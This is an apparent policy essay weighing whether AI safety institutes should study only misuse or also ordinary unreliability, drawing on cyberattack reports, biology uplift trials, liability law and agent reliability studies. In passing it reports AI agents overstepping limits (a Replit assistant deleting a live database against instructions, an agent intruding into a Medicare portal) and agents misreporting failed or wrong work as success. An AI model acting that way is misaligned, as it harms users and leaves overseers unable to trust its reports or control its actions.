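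Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that AI tools had enabled the DWP attack. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that he also said Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that his account of the DWP attack is an assessment, not a completed forensic finding. The government has not named the tools or the culprits. The monthly comparison can include only attacks in which somebody recognised the use of AI, so some of the increase may reflect better recognition.

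The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, gave a more useful description of the autumn's attacks. It said that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and that AI gave them no capabilities that ordinary attackers lacked. The attacks differed from earlier ones in their speed, persistence and low cost.

All this is good evidence that deliberate misuse is happening and getting cheaper, but weaker evidence about the gravest harm. DWP makes about 2.5 million payments worth £1.3bn every day, and an attack that stopped them for a month would be a national emergency. The attack in November, by contrast, closed websites. The NCSC thinks AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, but that is a forecast, and such an attack could be anything from a nuisance to a disaster.

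### Evidence from biology

People who expect AI misuse to cause mass casualties usually have biological weapons in mind. Biosecurity specialists who spoke to the Irish Times in September 2026 fear that AI could lower the barriers for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Sarin is a nerve gas that stays roughly where it is released, so a group that chose a contagious disease instead could do much more damage.

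*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this question that found a smaller effect than many people expected. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups received training only in laboratory safety and the general use of chatbots. Participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

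The tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus standing in for a dangerous one. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

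With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Unlike the main result, the rest of their data slightly favors AI. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, narrowly missing statistical significance), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are consistent with a modest benefit or none, but not with a huge one.

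The results differ when the work is done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. The usual explanation for the difference between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working in a lab and cannot get from text.

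That explanation now looks incomplete. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, for example about which DNA fragments to use. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Bad instructions therefore partly explain why the novices struggled in 2025, and that obstacle is shrinking. It is uncertain how much difficulty would remain with correct instructions, since novices would still have to carry them out. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

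Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judged in September 2026 that chatbots had so far affected biosecurity risk relatively little, according to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of an analysis in that newspaper. According to the analysis, more of the danger comes from models trained directly on genetic data. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used two such models to design complete genomes, and that 16 of their designs became viruses that infect and kill bacteria. Those researchers were experts, so their success is little evidence of what novices could do, but it does suggest that an institute worried about biology should look beyond chatbots.

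### Whether misuse is the gravest risk

The better argument for ranking misuse first is that an attacker chooses the circumstances, which nobody does in an accident. Someone who wants to kill many people can look for the place where a failure would kill the most, and try again if the first attempt fails. So the worst deliberate harms from a technology plausibly exceed its worst ordinary accidents, even if the accidents are far more frequent.

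This reasoning does not carry over to loss of control, because an AI system that resists correction might also keep trying. In a letter that Burnham quoted to MPs, AISI's staff wrote that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. An institute whose staff tell the prime minister this does not seem to regard criminals and hostile states as its only major concern. The argument from severity therefore supports the security scope better than the narrow one.

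### What the state can do that companies cannot

To judge whether a chatbot's answer would help a poisoner, evaluators need to know where real poisoners get stuck. Governments keep much of that knowledge secret, and a company's own testers may be unable to obtain it. In his letter of February 2025, Kyle listed the institute's partners, including the NCSC, the Home Office for research on crime, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which helps assess what advanced AI can do in sciences with military uses.

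Kyle also told the institute to test models wherever they came from. In July 2026 AISI and the US centre published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was behind the leading American models in hacking ability. A government needs to know this about a foreign model whether or not the developer chooses to measure it.

But the secrets and legal powers mostly belong to other parts of the state, and AISI depends on those bodies. Companies can also see what their users are doing in a way the state can't. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign, closed the accounts and alerted the authorities. Google DeepMind has a team that investigates suspicious activity across its models, and the leading companies vet people who want access to advanced capabilities.

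Recent British policy treats the two as complements. According to the Hindustan Times, the government has put £100m into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200m. The lab is supposed to speed up medical research and stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Asking companies for up to twice what the government was paying would have made little sense if they could not contribute to work on misuse.

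The state still has an advantage, which is larger for nerve agents than for most faulty products. A security clearance helps a tester a lot with weapons questions but very little with dosing software. The state also has an advantage when it sees the accidents itself. Britain runs a national health service, so its officials can learn things about dosing errors that no AI company knows. Special access is a reason for an institute to do particular work, and that work can concern accidents as well as crime.

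### Scarce money

The institutes are small beside the industry they study. The US centre gets about $10m a year, roughly one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. That puts the British budget at about $80m. The two companies' commitments to the British biosecurity laboratory alone could exceed both budgets combined.

An institute with limited resources has to choose what to work on, but that isn't a reason to choose deliberate harm in particular. Someone who wanted an institute to work only on faulty medical software could cite the same limits. Some of the work also overlaps, though people who appeal to scarcity tend to assume that each subject needs its own staff and equipment. In 2026 AISI released one tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did during a long test and another that stops a test once the estimates are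 precise enough. Evaluators could use either tool to study hacking or everyday mistakes.

The skills needed for the two kinds of work overlap only partly. An expert on nerve agents cannot easily switch to hospital software, and testers looking for misuse try to find the most a model can do, while reliability depends on how it behaves over repeated, ordinary use. An institute that tried to cover every serious failure in medicine, transport and finance would probably do much of it badly, which is a good reason to choose a few technical failures carefully. Anyone who wants to exclude them all would have to show that even the best reliability project is worth less than the weakest misuse project.

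### Whether a narrower mandate lasts longer

The political argument is that parties which agree on little else all want to stop terrorists and fraudsters, but disagree about which decisions count as discriminatory and what people should be free to say. If an institute takes up those questions, an incoming government may see it as the previous government's political project and close it, which would also end its work on weapons.

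The politics of early 2025 made this fear reasonable. President Trump had just rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the American and British governments both declined to sign the summit's declaration. The British institute was renamed a few days later, which Meyer read as part of a strategy of falling into line with Trump. Kyle presented the change differently, saying that the main job of any government was to keep its citizens safe and protected, an aim few opponents would campaign against.

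Hogarth's claim that the institute had focused on security from the start would have been useful in the same way, because a new minister would find nothing to remove from a body that had always done uncontroversial work. But he oversimplified the institute's history. Meyer pointed out that the previous government had asked it to study how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and that the institute had invited grant applications on those subjects.

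In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was hopeful. Its president, Brad Carson, whom MacKenzie quotes, attributed the centre's survival to bipartisan support from lawmakers and to support from industry groups and the public. He welcomed the renamed centre's focus on security vulnerabilities, but said that lawmakers still had to make sure it had enough resources and authority.

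Narrowing the mandate may have helped the centre survive, since an institute that had insisted on studying bias might well have closed in 2025. But it did not make the centre stable. By late 2026 the centre had changed its name again, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, which makes its survival worth much less.

The British experience fits the theory no better. The institute kept its broad founding mandate when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, and the new government narrowed that mandate only seven months later. The narrower mandate has since survived a change of prime minister, but this is an easier test because the same party stayed in power. Work on bias did prove vulnerable, as the theory predicts, but there is little sign that it endangered the institute as a whole.

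The renaming also didn't end research on politically sensitive subjects. AISI published a study in September 2025 of whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and a large study that December of how AI persuades people. In November 2026, Burnham used the institute's warning about loss of control to help argue for an international agreement. He seems to value the institute at least as much for that warning as for its work on crime.

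A deeper problem with the political argument is that work on deliberate harm is not always less controversial than work on technical failure. An institute that studies a foreign disinformation campaign has to say which political claims are false, but no party favours blackouts, whether an attack or a fault causes them. Lutnick complained that people had used *national security* as an excuse for censorship, so the security label did not protect earlier work from the accusation of censorship, as it was supposed to. Someone who wanted to keep an institute out of party politics would drop disputes about speech and fairness, including some that involve deliberate harm, but would have no reason to drop engineering faults.

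### The premise about what others will do

The remaining assumption is that others will deal with unreliable AI. Kyle relied on a version of it when he told MPs that other parts of his department were already handling bias and the safe adoption of AI. Companies and regulators do some work on faulty products, but the argument works only if they do so much that an institute's next pound would prevent more harm if spent on misuse than on unreliability.

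An example with invented figures shows how the best use of an institute's money can depend on what others are already doing. Suppose an institute has £5m left to spend this year, and expects misuse to cause £1bn of losses and unreliable AI to cause £3bn. Spending the money on misuse would reduce those losses by 2% more than would happen anyway, or £20m. Spending it on unreliability might reduce those losses by an extra 0.3% (£9m) if others are already doing most of the useful work, or 1% (£30m) if they are not.

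| Use of the £5m (all figures invented) | Expected loss | Extra reduction | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | £1bn | 2% | £20m |
| Reliability, if others do most of the work | £3bn | 0.3% | £9m |
| Reliability, if others leave a large gap | £3bn | 1% | £30m |

All three uses are worth more than they cost, so with enough money the institute would do both kinds of work. With only £5m it has to rank them, and the size of the problem does not determine the ranking. Unreliability causes three times the losses that misuse does in both of the last two rows, but spending on misuse is the better use of the money in one row and the worse in the other. The two are equally good uses of the money when the extra reduction in losses from unreliability is two-thirds of one per cent.

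Real officials would be much less sure of their figures. An expected loss of £1bn from misuse might represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe, and nobody can estimate such a chance with any confidence. If the true chance were one in two thousand, spending on misuse would avoid only £10m of losses, barely more than the lower figure for reliability. The first million pounds spent on a neglected problem may also achieve more than the fifth million spent on a familiar one, in which case the institute should split the money.

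Officials may also not know how much others will do. Let $q$ be the probability that others do most of the work on reliability. Spending the £5m there then avoids an expected loss, in millions of pounds, of

$$9q + 30(1-q) = 30 - 21q$$

This equals the £20m from misuse when $q = 10/21$, or about 48%. On these figures, an official should spend the money on misuse if she thinks it more likely than not that companies and regulators will deal with unreliable AI, but on reliability if she puts the chance at a third, even if her estimate of the danger from terrorists is the same in both cases.

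## Whether companies and other public bodies deal with unreliable AI

Companies have a reason to make AI reliable, since customers stop paying for products that don't work. They have less reason to prevent failures that hurt people who aren't their customers. When Kyle told MPs that other officials were handling the safe adoption of AI, he was in effect relying on companies, courts and regulators to deal with both kinds of failure, though they do much better when the person harmed is a customer.

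### When a company will pay for a repair

Suppose that a fault in an AI product will cause £10m of losses unless the developer spends £4m on repairing it. The repair is worth making, because it leaves people £6m better off overall. But the developer compares the £4m with what the fault will cost the company itself in refunds, damages and lost business. If the company bears a share $s$ of the losses, it makes the repair only if, in millions of pounds,

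$$10s > 4$$

which means that $s$ has to be more than 40%.

Paying customers can often make the supplier bear enough of the losses from a fault to justify repairing it. In an example from Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), a retailer's AI system badly underestimates Christmas demand for a best-selling product, and the retailer loses millions in sales. Suppose that forecasts like this cost retailers £10m altogether, and that the fault would cost the supplier £4m to repair. If the supplier's contracts oblige it to repay £3m, and it loses £2m in profit from customers who leave, it bears £5m and makes the repair. If the contracts cap its payments at £1m, it bears only £3m and leaves the fault alone. A big retailer can negotiate over the cap or insist on a trial, but a corner shop has to accept the standard terms and may not discover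 how bad the forecasts are until after Christmas.

People who are harmed by an AI system but aren't its customers can't enforce a contract with the developer or take their business elsewhere. Suppose an AI system that letting agents use to screen tenants confuses some applicants with people of the same name who have bad debts, and the applicants lose £10m in total. If half of them find out that the software was at fault, half of those make a claim, and half of the claimants recover everything they lost, the total paid is £1.25m. Even if the agents passed that whole bill on to the developer, it would be less than the cost of the repair, so the developer would not make it. For the repair to pay for itself, each of the three proportions would have to be about 74%, which would bring the total paid to about £4m.

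General-purpose models add a further difficulty because many businesses build their products on the same one. If a fault in one model costs each of 1,000 businesses £10,000, they lose £10m in total and would gain by jointly paying £4m for a repair. But no single business would pay more than £10,000, and none can repair a model it doesn't own. They could threaten to switch to a competing model, provided they knew that their current model was causing the trouble and that the competing one was better.

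The incentive is usually weakest when a criminal uses the product. If a fraudster clones someone's voice, the fraudster is the developer's customer and has no complaint, and the victim may never learn which tool he used. On this reasoning, companies will neglect misuse even more than faults that hurt strangers, which supports Kyle's decision to concentrate the institute's work on misuse. But companies do spend money on catching criminals, probably in part to avoid scandals and new laws. Those motives should also lead them to repair a fault that kills strangers, if somebody can connect the deaths to the product.

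Even full liability would not give a company enough reason to prevent a failure large enough to bankrupt it. A one-in-10,000 chance of a failure that costs £1 trillion is an expected loss of £100m. A company worth £50bn cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is £5m, even if a court would hold it liable for the full amount. It would therefore refuse to spend £20m on removing the danger, although this would prevent an expected loss of £100m. Disasters on this scale are hypothetical, but institutes say they care about them most.

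Companies also have too little reason to pay for research that their competitors can use. A developer that finds a better general method of measuring reliability pays for all the work, but other firms get much of the benefit once it publishes. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, has called on the US government to support research on reliability and security for similar reasons. It cited a poll in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI, and argued that low trust would slow the spread of useful applications. Low trust hurts every developer, including the careful ones, so each would benefit if the others' systems were more reliable but can do little to make them so.

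"Unreliable AI" is therefore too broad a category for the premise. An official can reasonably expect suppliers to correct bad sales forecasts for large customers, but has much less reason to expect them to protect the tenants or to find a fault that costs each of a thousand businesses a little.

### What liability adds

The law can make developers bear a larger share of the losses by requiring them to compensate more of the people they harm. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which gives guidance on how English law applies to new technology, published a statement on liability for harm from AI. The taskforce concluded that existing law could largely cope, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement is more an informed prediction than a record of court decisions. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that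 few cases have reached the courts and that the taskforce considered only unintended harm. The taskforce also left out several subjects, including data protection and public bodies' use of AI.

The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes between the companies in a supply chain. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* notes that cases are harder where no contract exists, and the victim then usually has to prove negligence. In SCL's summary of the likely results, people who use AI carelessly will probably be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of single-task applications may often owe a duty of care. Developers of general-purpose models will generally be less exposed to liability when the harm comes from a use they could not foresee or that somebody else failed to test properly.

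This is reasonable when a business has used a model for something unsuitable. A letting agent that never checked its screening system against real applicants deserves to pay. It works badly when the fault is in the model, because the law puts most of the pressure on businesses that cannot fix it. They can only test the product, switch it off or complain to the developer. The 1,000 businesses in the earlier example are in this position, and making each of them fully liable for its own £10,000 would not change the result.

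A victim who has to prove negligence also loses if everybody was careful and the system failed anyway. English law allows some claims without proof of fault under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but in the taskforce's view these typically cover AI only when it is part of a physical product. So if a pump injures a patient because its built-in AI miscalculated a dose, the patient might have a claim without showing that anyone was careless. If a nurse got the same wrong dose from an online service, the patient generally would not have such a claim. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing these rules.

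The European Union has already revised its Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. Inside Privacy reports that the revised directive covers AI and other software. Victims can claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* reports that claimants gain access to evidence, and that courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. In the tenants' calculation, this help with proof would raise the proportion of claimants who win.

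The new rules apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the EU had to correct this date in the original text. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third had published draft bills. Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so people injured by faulty software may soon find it easier to claim in Belfast than in Liverpool.

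The directive leaves large gaps even where governments implement it on time. It covers individuals' compensation for injury and for damage to property or data, but not for other financial losses, so neither the retailer nor the rejected tenants could use it. Products already on the market stay under the old rules. Victims also still have to suspect that AI was involved before they can make a claim. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both Houses of Parliament, found that people often don't know that AI is being used in ways that affect them, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

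Liability is therefore likely to be most effective against failures that visibly injure someone soon after a known product goes wrong, as with the dosing pump. It is likely to be less effective against a small error that makes thousands of decisions slightly worse, even though the total harm could be greater.

### Who can examine the model

Regulators can act before anyone sues, but in Britain most of them can examine only how people use an AI system. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the government believed the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use". Under this approach, a health regulator deals with AI in hospitals and a financial regulator with AI in banks. This has clear advantages in the case of the miscalculated dose, because a general expert on AI may not know which doses are dangerous or how a ward checks them.

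Britain has at least 13 regulators with responsibilities for AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Regulators told the Joint Committee in February 2026 that they needed more money and closer cooperation, and that legal powers alone would not be enough. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, said that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable" under existing legislation.

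In its press release *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the Joint Committee on Human Rights said that UK law applies mainly after somebody deploys an AI system, which leaves users responsible for problems that designers may have caused. The committee also said that regulators cannot test systems before release or stop the release of one that poses unacceptable risks.

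A fault in a general-purpose model can look like several unrelated problems. If a model tends to confuse "twice a day" with "every two days", a health regulator might notice wrong doses while a financial regulator notices missed payments. Each could tell the companies it oversees to check their products, but neither could examine the model itself to find out whether both problems had the same cause. The regulators might also never share what they found.

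Private firms could fill some of the gap by selling assurance, the checks on AI systems that Kyle mentioned in his letter. Narayan has listed three ways the government is trying to ensure that companies develop AI responsibly: the AI Security Institute, regulation at the point of use, and a wider assurance sector. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the sector employs about 12,500 people and adds more than £1bn a year to the economy. The government published a roadmap for the sector in 2025, with an £11m fund for new methods and an estimate that the market could be worth nearly £20bn a year by 2030.

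That estimate depends on the right government interventions, and even in a large market, assurance firms would not necessarily test for the right faults. A firm can examine only what its client is able and willing to show it. A hospital can hire one to test its own dosing software, but it can't give the firm access to the inner workings of an American developer's model. The client also decides which tests to pay for. A supplier that wants to win contracts has good reason to buy a test of its forecasts' accuracy, but little reason to buy one that might reveal harm to people who will never be its customers. An innovation fund alone does not change that incentive, but a requirement to test for such harm would.

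So British arrangements have a gap. Sector regulators are responsible for ordinary failures but cannot test a general-purpose model before its release. The AI Security Institute can often test the model, if the developer agrees, but it looks mainly for misuse and loss of control. Kyle was right that other people worked on the safe adoption of AI, but he did not show that any of them could examine the underlying model that many products share.

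In the United States, NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks treats reliability as one of the qualities of trustworthy AI. The framework is separate from the work of the US centre. A hospital or a developer can use it to decide what to check and who should be responsible for checking. But NIST does not inspect their systems to see whether they followed the advice, so the framework gives officials no information about the model or how it is used.

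The EU's AI Act goes further by putting duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information and test a model itself, so its access doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill. But systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models. An ordinary dosing error would normally come under the Act's separate rules on high-risk uses, which focus on the finished product. The Act therefore only partly closes the gap for Europeans, and Britain benefits only to the extent that companies sell the same improved models there.

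### The British package of October 2026

On 12 October 2026 Narayan announced measures that might have given the government a better view of AI failures. He addressed unreliability as well as crime, telling developers to investigate unexpected behaviour and not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).

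The most developed parts of the package dealt with attackers. Officials had already used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, and Narayan wanted to extend that work. Infosecurity Magazine reported his claim that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. He had no comparable figure for faults in the AI systems public bodies were using.

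The proposal most relevant to failures without an attacker was to report incidents and near misses. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, such as a wrong dose that a nurse notices in time. Near misses are useful because they reveal a fault before it hurts anyone, and they usually outnumber accidents. The Cabinet Office said the government would examine how to identify, report and quickly learn from them, according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

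The likely vehicle is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ministers would amend it to address AI-powered threats and loss of control. Tech.eu reported only that the government was exploring changes to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. A reporting duty in a cyber security law could still cover ordinary failures if Parliament defined "incident" by its effects. If the definition required an attack or an agent escaping control, a hospital would have no duty to report a dose miscalculated by AI.

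Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the package contained "no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" and no new regulatory power. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, she added that even incident reporting was only under consideration and might apply to operators of essential services rather than AI companies.

Her point about operators matters most for unreliability. A hospital can report that its software suggested the wrong dose, but it usually cannot say whether the underlying model made similar mistakes in other hospitals, or what the developer knew about them. The developer may be able to find such mistakes by comparing complaints from many customers. Reports from operators alone could still reveal a pattern if one office collected them all and asked which model each product used. Otherwise, the regulators would learn little more about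 the models from additional reports on separate products.

Reporting also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Neal Swaelens, chief executive of the security company Manifold, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting needed proper oversight of what agents do as they work. He pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal had taken months to detect and disclose. A plausible wrong answer may be even harder to notice, because it may not leave the kind of traces that security staff can find after an intrusion.

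In 2024 Shaffer Shane, writing for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had already proposed that the science and technology ministry should be able to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents. He suggested a pilot database that would start with the most urgent gap and might eventually collect reports from every UK regulator. This would have removed much of the difficulty of sharing information. Two years later ministers were still considering how to collect the reports.

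### Proposals for another home

The work could be divided better without an AI safety institute testing everything. Several people have proposed new or larger public bodies, but the proposals differ in which failures these bodies would catch.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* is mostly a plan for a larger US centre, although its title suggests a body concerned with ordinary unreliability. The centre would cost $155m to $275m to set up and $67m to $155m a year to run, at least six times the existing centre's budget. It would test advanced models, warn the president about emergencies, and pay for research on alignment, control and security. Its mandate would cover "large-scale AI risks", which is close to the security scope.

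Some of the proposed research could still make everyday products more dependable, and the memo argues that it would encourage businesses to adopt AI. Under the plan, the White House would also study whether officials need a system for reporting incidents and the power to demand evidence, like the power the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes. That power would help with serious failures whatever their cause. But the proposal does not commit the new staff to looking for faults in hospital software, so a government that adopted it would still need someone else to do that.

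The Joint Committee's proposal of September 2026 would reach ordinary failures more directly. It would create a single AI regulator, established by law and independent of government, that could test systems, approve high-risk uses in advance and order companies to withdraw dangerous products. According to Mondaq, developers would also have to give the businesses using their models enough information to do their own checks. This would partly solve the problem of the 1,000 businesses, which can currently be liable for a fault they have no means of finding.

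The committee would also give the AI Security Institute a legal basis and require developers of powerful models to submit them for testing by the institute. The UK would then have two bodies testing AI, and ministers would have to decide which one looked for ordinary mistakes in general-purpose models. If each assumed the other was doing it, the present gap would remain. The committee focused on human rights, especially discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, so it had less reason to settle who should study a faulty controller in a water plant.

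Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that a single regulator for all sectors might impose the same rules on each and lack the specialist knowledge needed to understand how hospitals or law firms use AI. This is a strong objection to moving all the work to one body, but a much weaker one to having a central body examine the models and leave their uses to sector regulators, since a health regulator's knowledge of hospitals does not give it access to a developer's model.

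MLex's *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group* (2026) reports a similar request from the Open Rights Group, for an independent body with the power to block deployments and require audits. The government has accepted neither plan. Its reply to the committee was due by 14 November, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed with no commitments. For now, an official deciding how to spend an institute's money should not count on a new regulator to deal with unreliable AI.

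Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed a smaller change in November 2026, shortly after American officials temporarily cut off British access to new models. They want the AI Security Institute to help private assurance firms become trusted providers. The institute would keep developing Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, which other countries' institutes and independent testers already use. It would also help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical national infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service could then certify the firms that met them.

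The plan suits a small institute, because its staff would write standards and tools for many testers to use rather than examine every product themselves. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching those staff. They acknowledge that the role lies outside the institute's current remit and that widening the remit would take a political decision, but they think no other public body is better placed to take on the role. If they are right, Kyle's reason for leaving assurance to others becomes a reason to involve the institute, at least in setting the standards.

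Assurance firms would still need someone to hire them. The government can create demand for their work when it is the buyer, for example by refusing to buy dosing software for public hospitals until a certified firm has tested it. That protects patients, who are not themselves the developer's customers. It doesn't help the rejected tenants, because the letting agents and their supplier could keep operating without a certificate.

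## The argument for including technical failure

Tenants who lose a flat because software confused them with somebody else have no criminal to report to the police, and in Britain no public body has the job of finding the fault. People who want AI safety institutes to take on technical failure need five premises:

1. AI systems in everyday use still fail often enough to matter.
2. Many services run on the same model, so one defect can recur in all of them.
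3. The businesses that use a model cannot find such defects by themselves.
4. Safeguards against misuse also depend on models behaving reliably.
5. An institute with early access to new models is the body best placed to look.

Together these premises support the broad scope. The premise about safeguards differs somewhat from the others, because someone who cares only about criminals could accept it. The argument depends a good deal on the claim about who is best placed to deal with technical failure, since a problem can be serious and neglected without being a job for an AI safety institute.

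### How often agents fail

Testers usually report how often an AI system succeeds at a single attempt, but a business also needs to know how consistently it succeeds over repeated attempts before relying on it. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 office tasks, such as refunding part of an order, changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim. The agent talked to a simulated customer and worked in a company's simulated records. It passed only if it made the correct changes to the records and no others. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

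| Model | Successful attempts | Tasks it got right all 20 times | Success rate on its other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 46% |

Opus 5 had the best overall score, 66.5%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about one task in 3,500. It did so on nearly half of them, so its failures were concentrated in the other half, and a manager who knew which tasks those were could use it fairly safely. Qwen3.8-27B is harder to manage because it succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks but every time on only 11%, so one successful trial is a poor guide to the next.

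Some failures were not visible. In about 80% of failed attempts, averaged across the models, the agent had a problem with a tool and did not recover, sometimes continuing as though the step had worked. In another 10%, it updated a record wrongly and might still report success. These wrong updates are probably the most worrying failures for a business, because an agent that stops with an error message at least prompts someone to check. They made up only 2% of Opus 5's failures.

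*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a smaller test with a similar result. An agent attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 24 of them at least once, but only 12 every time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of the subject. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions and made the agents' tools fail at random. They concluded that accuracy had risen steeply over two years while reliability had improved only a little.

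Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scored 15 models on a scale where 1 means that an agent always gets the same result on a task and 0 means that it succeeds half the time. The models scored between 0.55 and 0.87. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but rewording the instructions, which would hardly affect a human clerk, reduced their successes by between 4% and 24%. In the airline tasks, they most often broke the rule against charging or refunding the wrong amount, although the newest models broke rules much less often than the older ones.

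The headline comparison between accuracy and reliability needs some caution. Accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, while even the least accurate model scored 0.69 out of 1 on the overall reliability index, so the index had much less room to rise. A model can also score well on consistency by failing consistently, which is mainly why the least accurate one scored 0.80 on that measure. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two sets of tasks are a narrow sample and that they relied on an AI model to judge which rules the agents had broken. Their study is better evidence that agents behave unpredictably than that they are failing to improve.

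Models are improving, but that may not solve the problem. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded in only 32% of attempts at the office tasks, less than half of Opus 5's rate. Rabanser and colleagues concede that a perfect model would be perfectly reliable, but point out that today's models are far from perfect. People also tend to supervise a tool less as it improves, so more errors can get through. Suppose an agent gets 90% of 1,000 tasks right and a clerk catches 95 of its 100 errors, missing five. If a better agent gets 99% right and the company therefore stops having a clerk check its work, all ten of its errors get through.

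Technical failures also happen outside the laboratory. Rabanser and colleagues mention a programming assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. The expense is easier to see with cars. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis, recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, the most common concern about AI was unreliability. This is evidence that many people notice the problem, but it doesn't measure how much damage the problem does.

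### What incident databases record

Individual cases prove little about how common failures are, so people on both sides cite databases that count incidents. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers fill with reports of alleged harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which classifies the database's contents, counted 1,366 incidents from 5,499 reports in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor that gathers news stories automatically. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives its total as 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could have led to harm.

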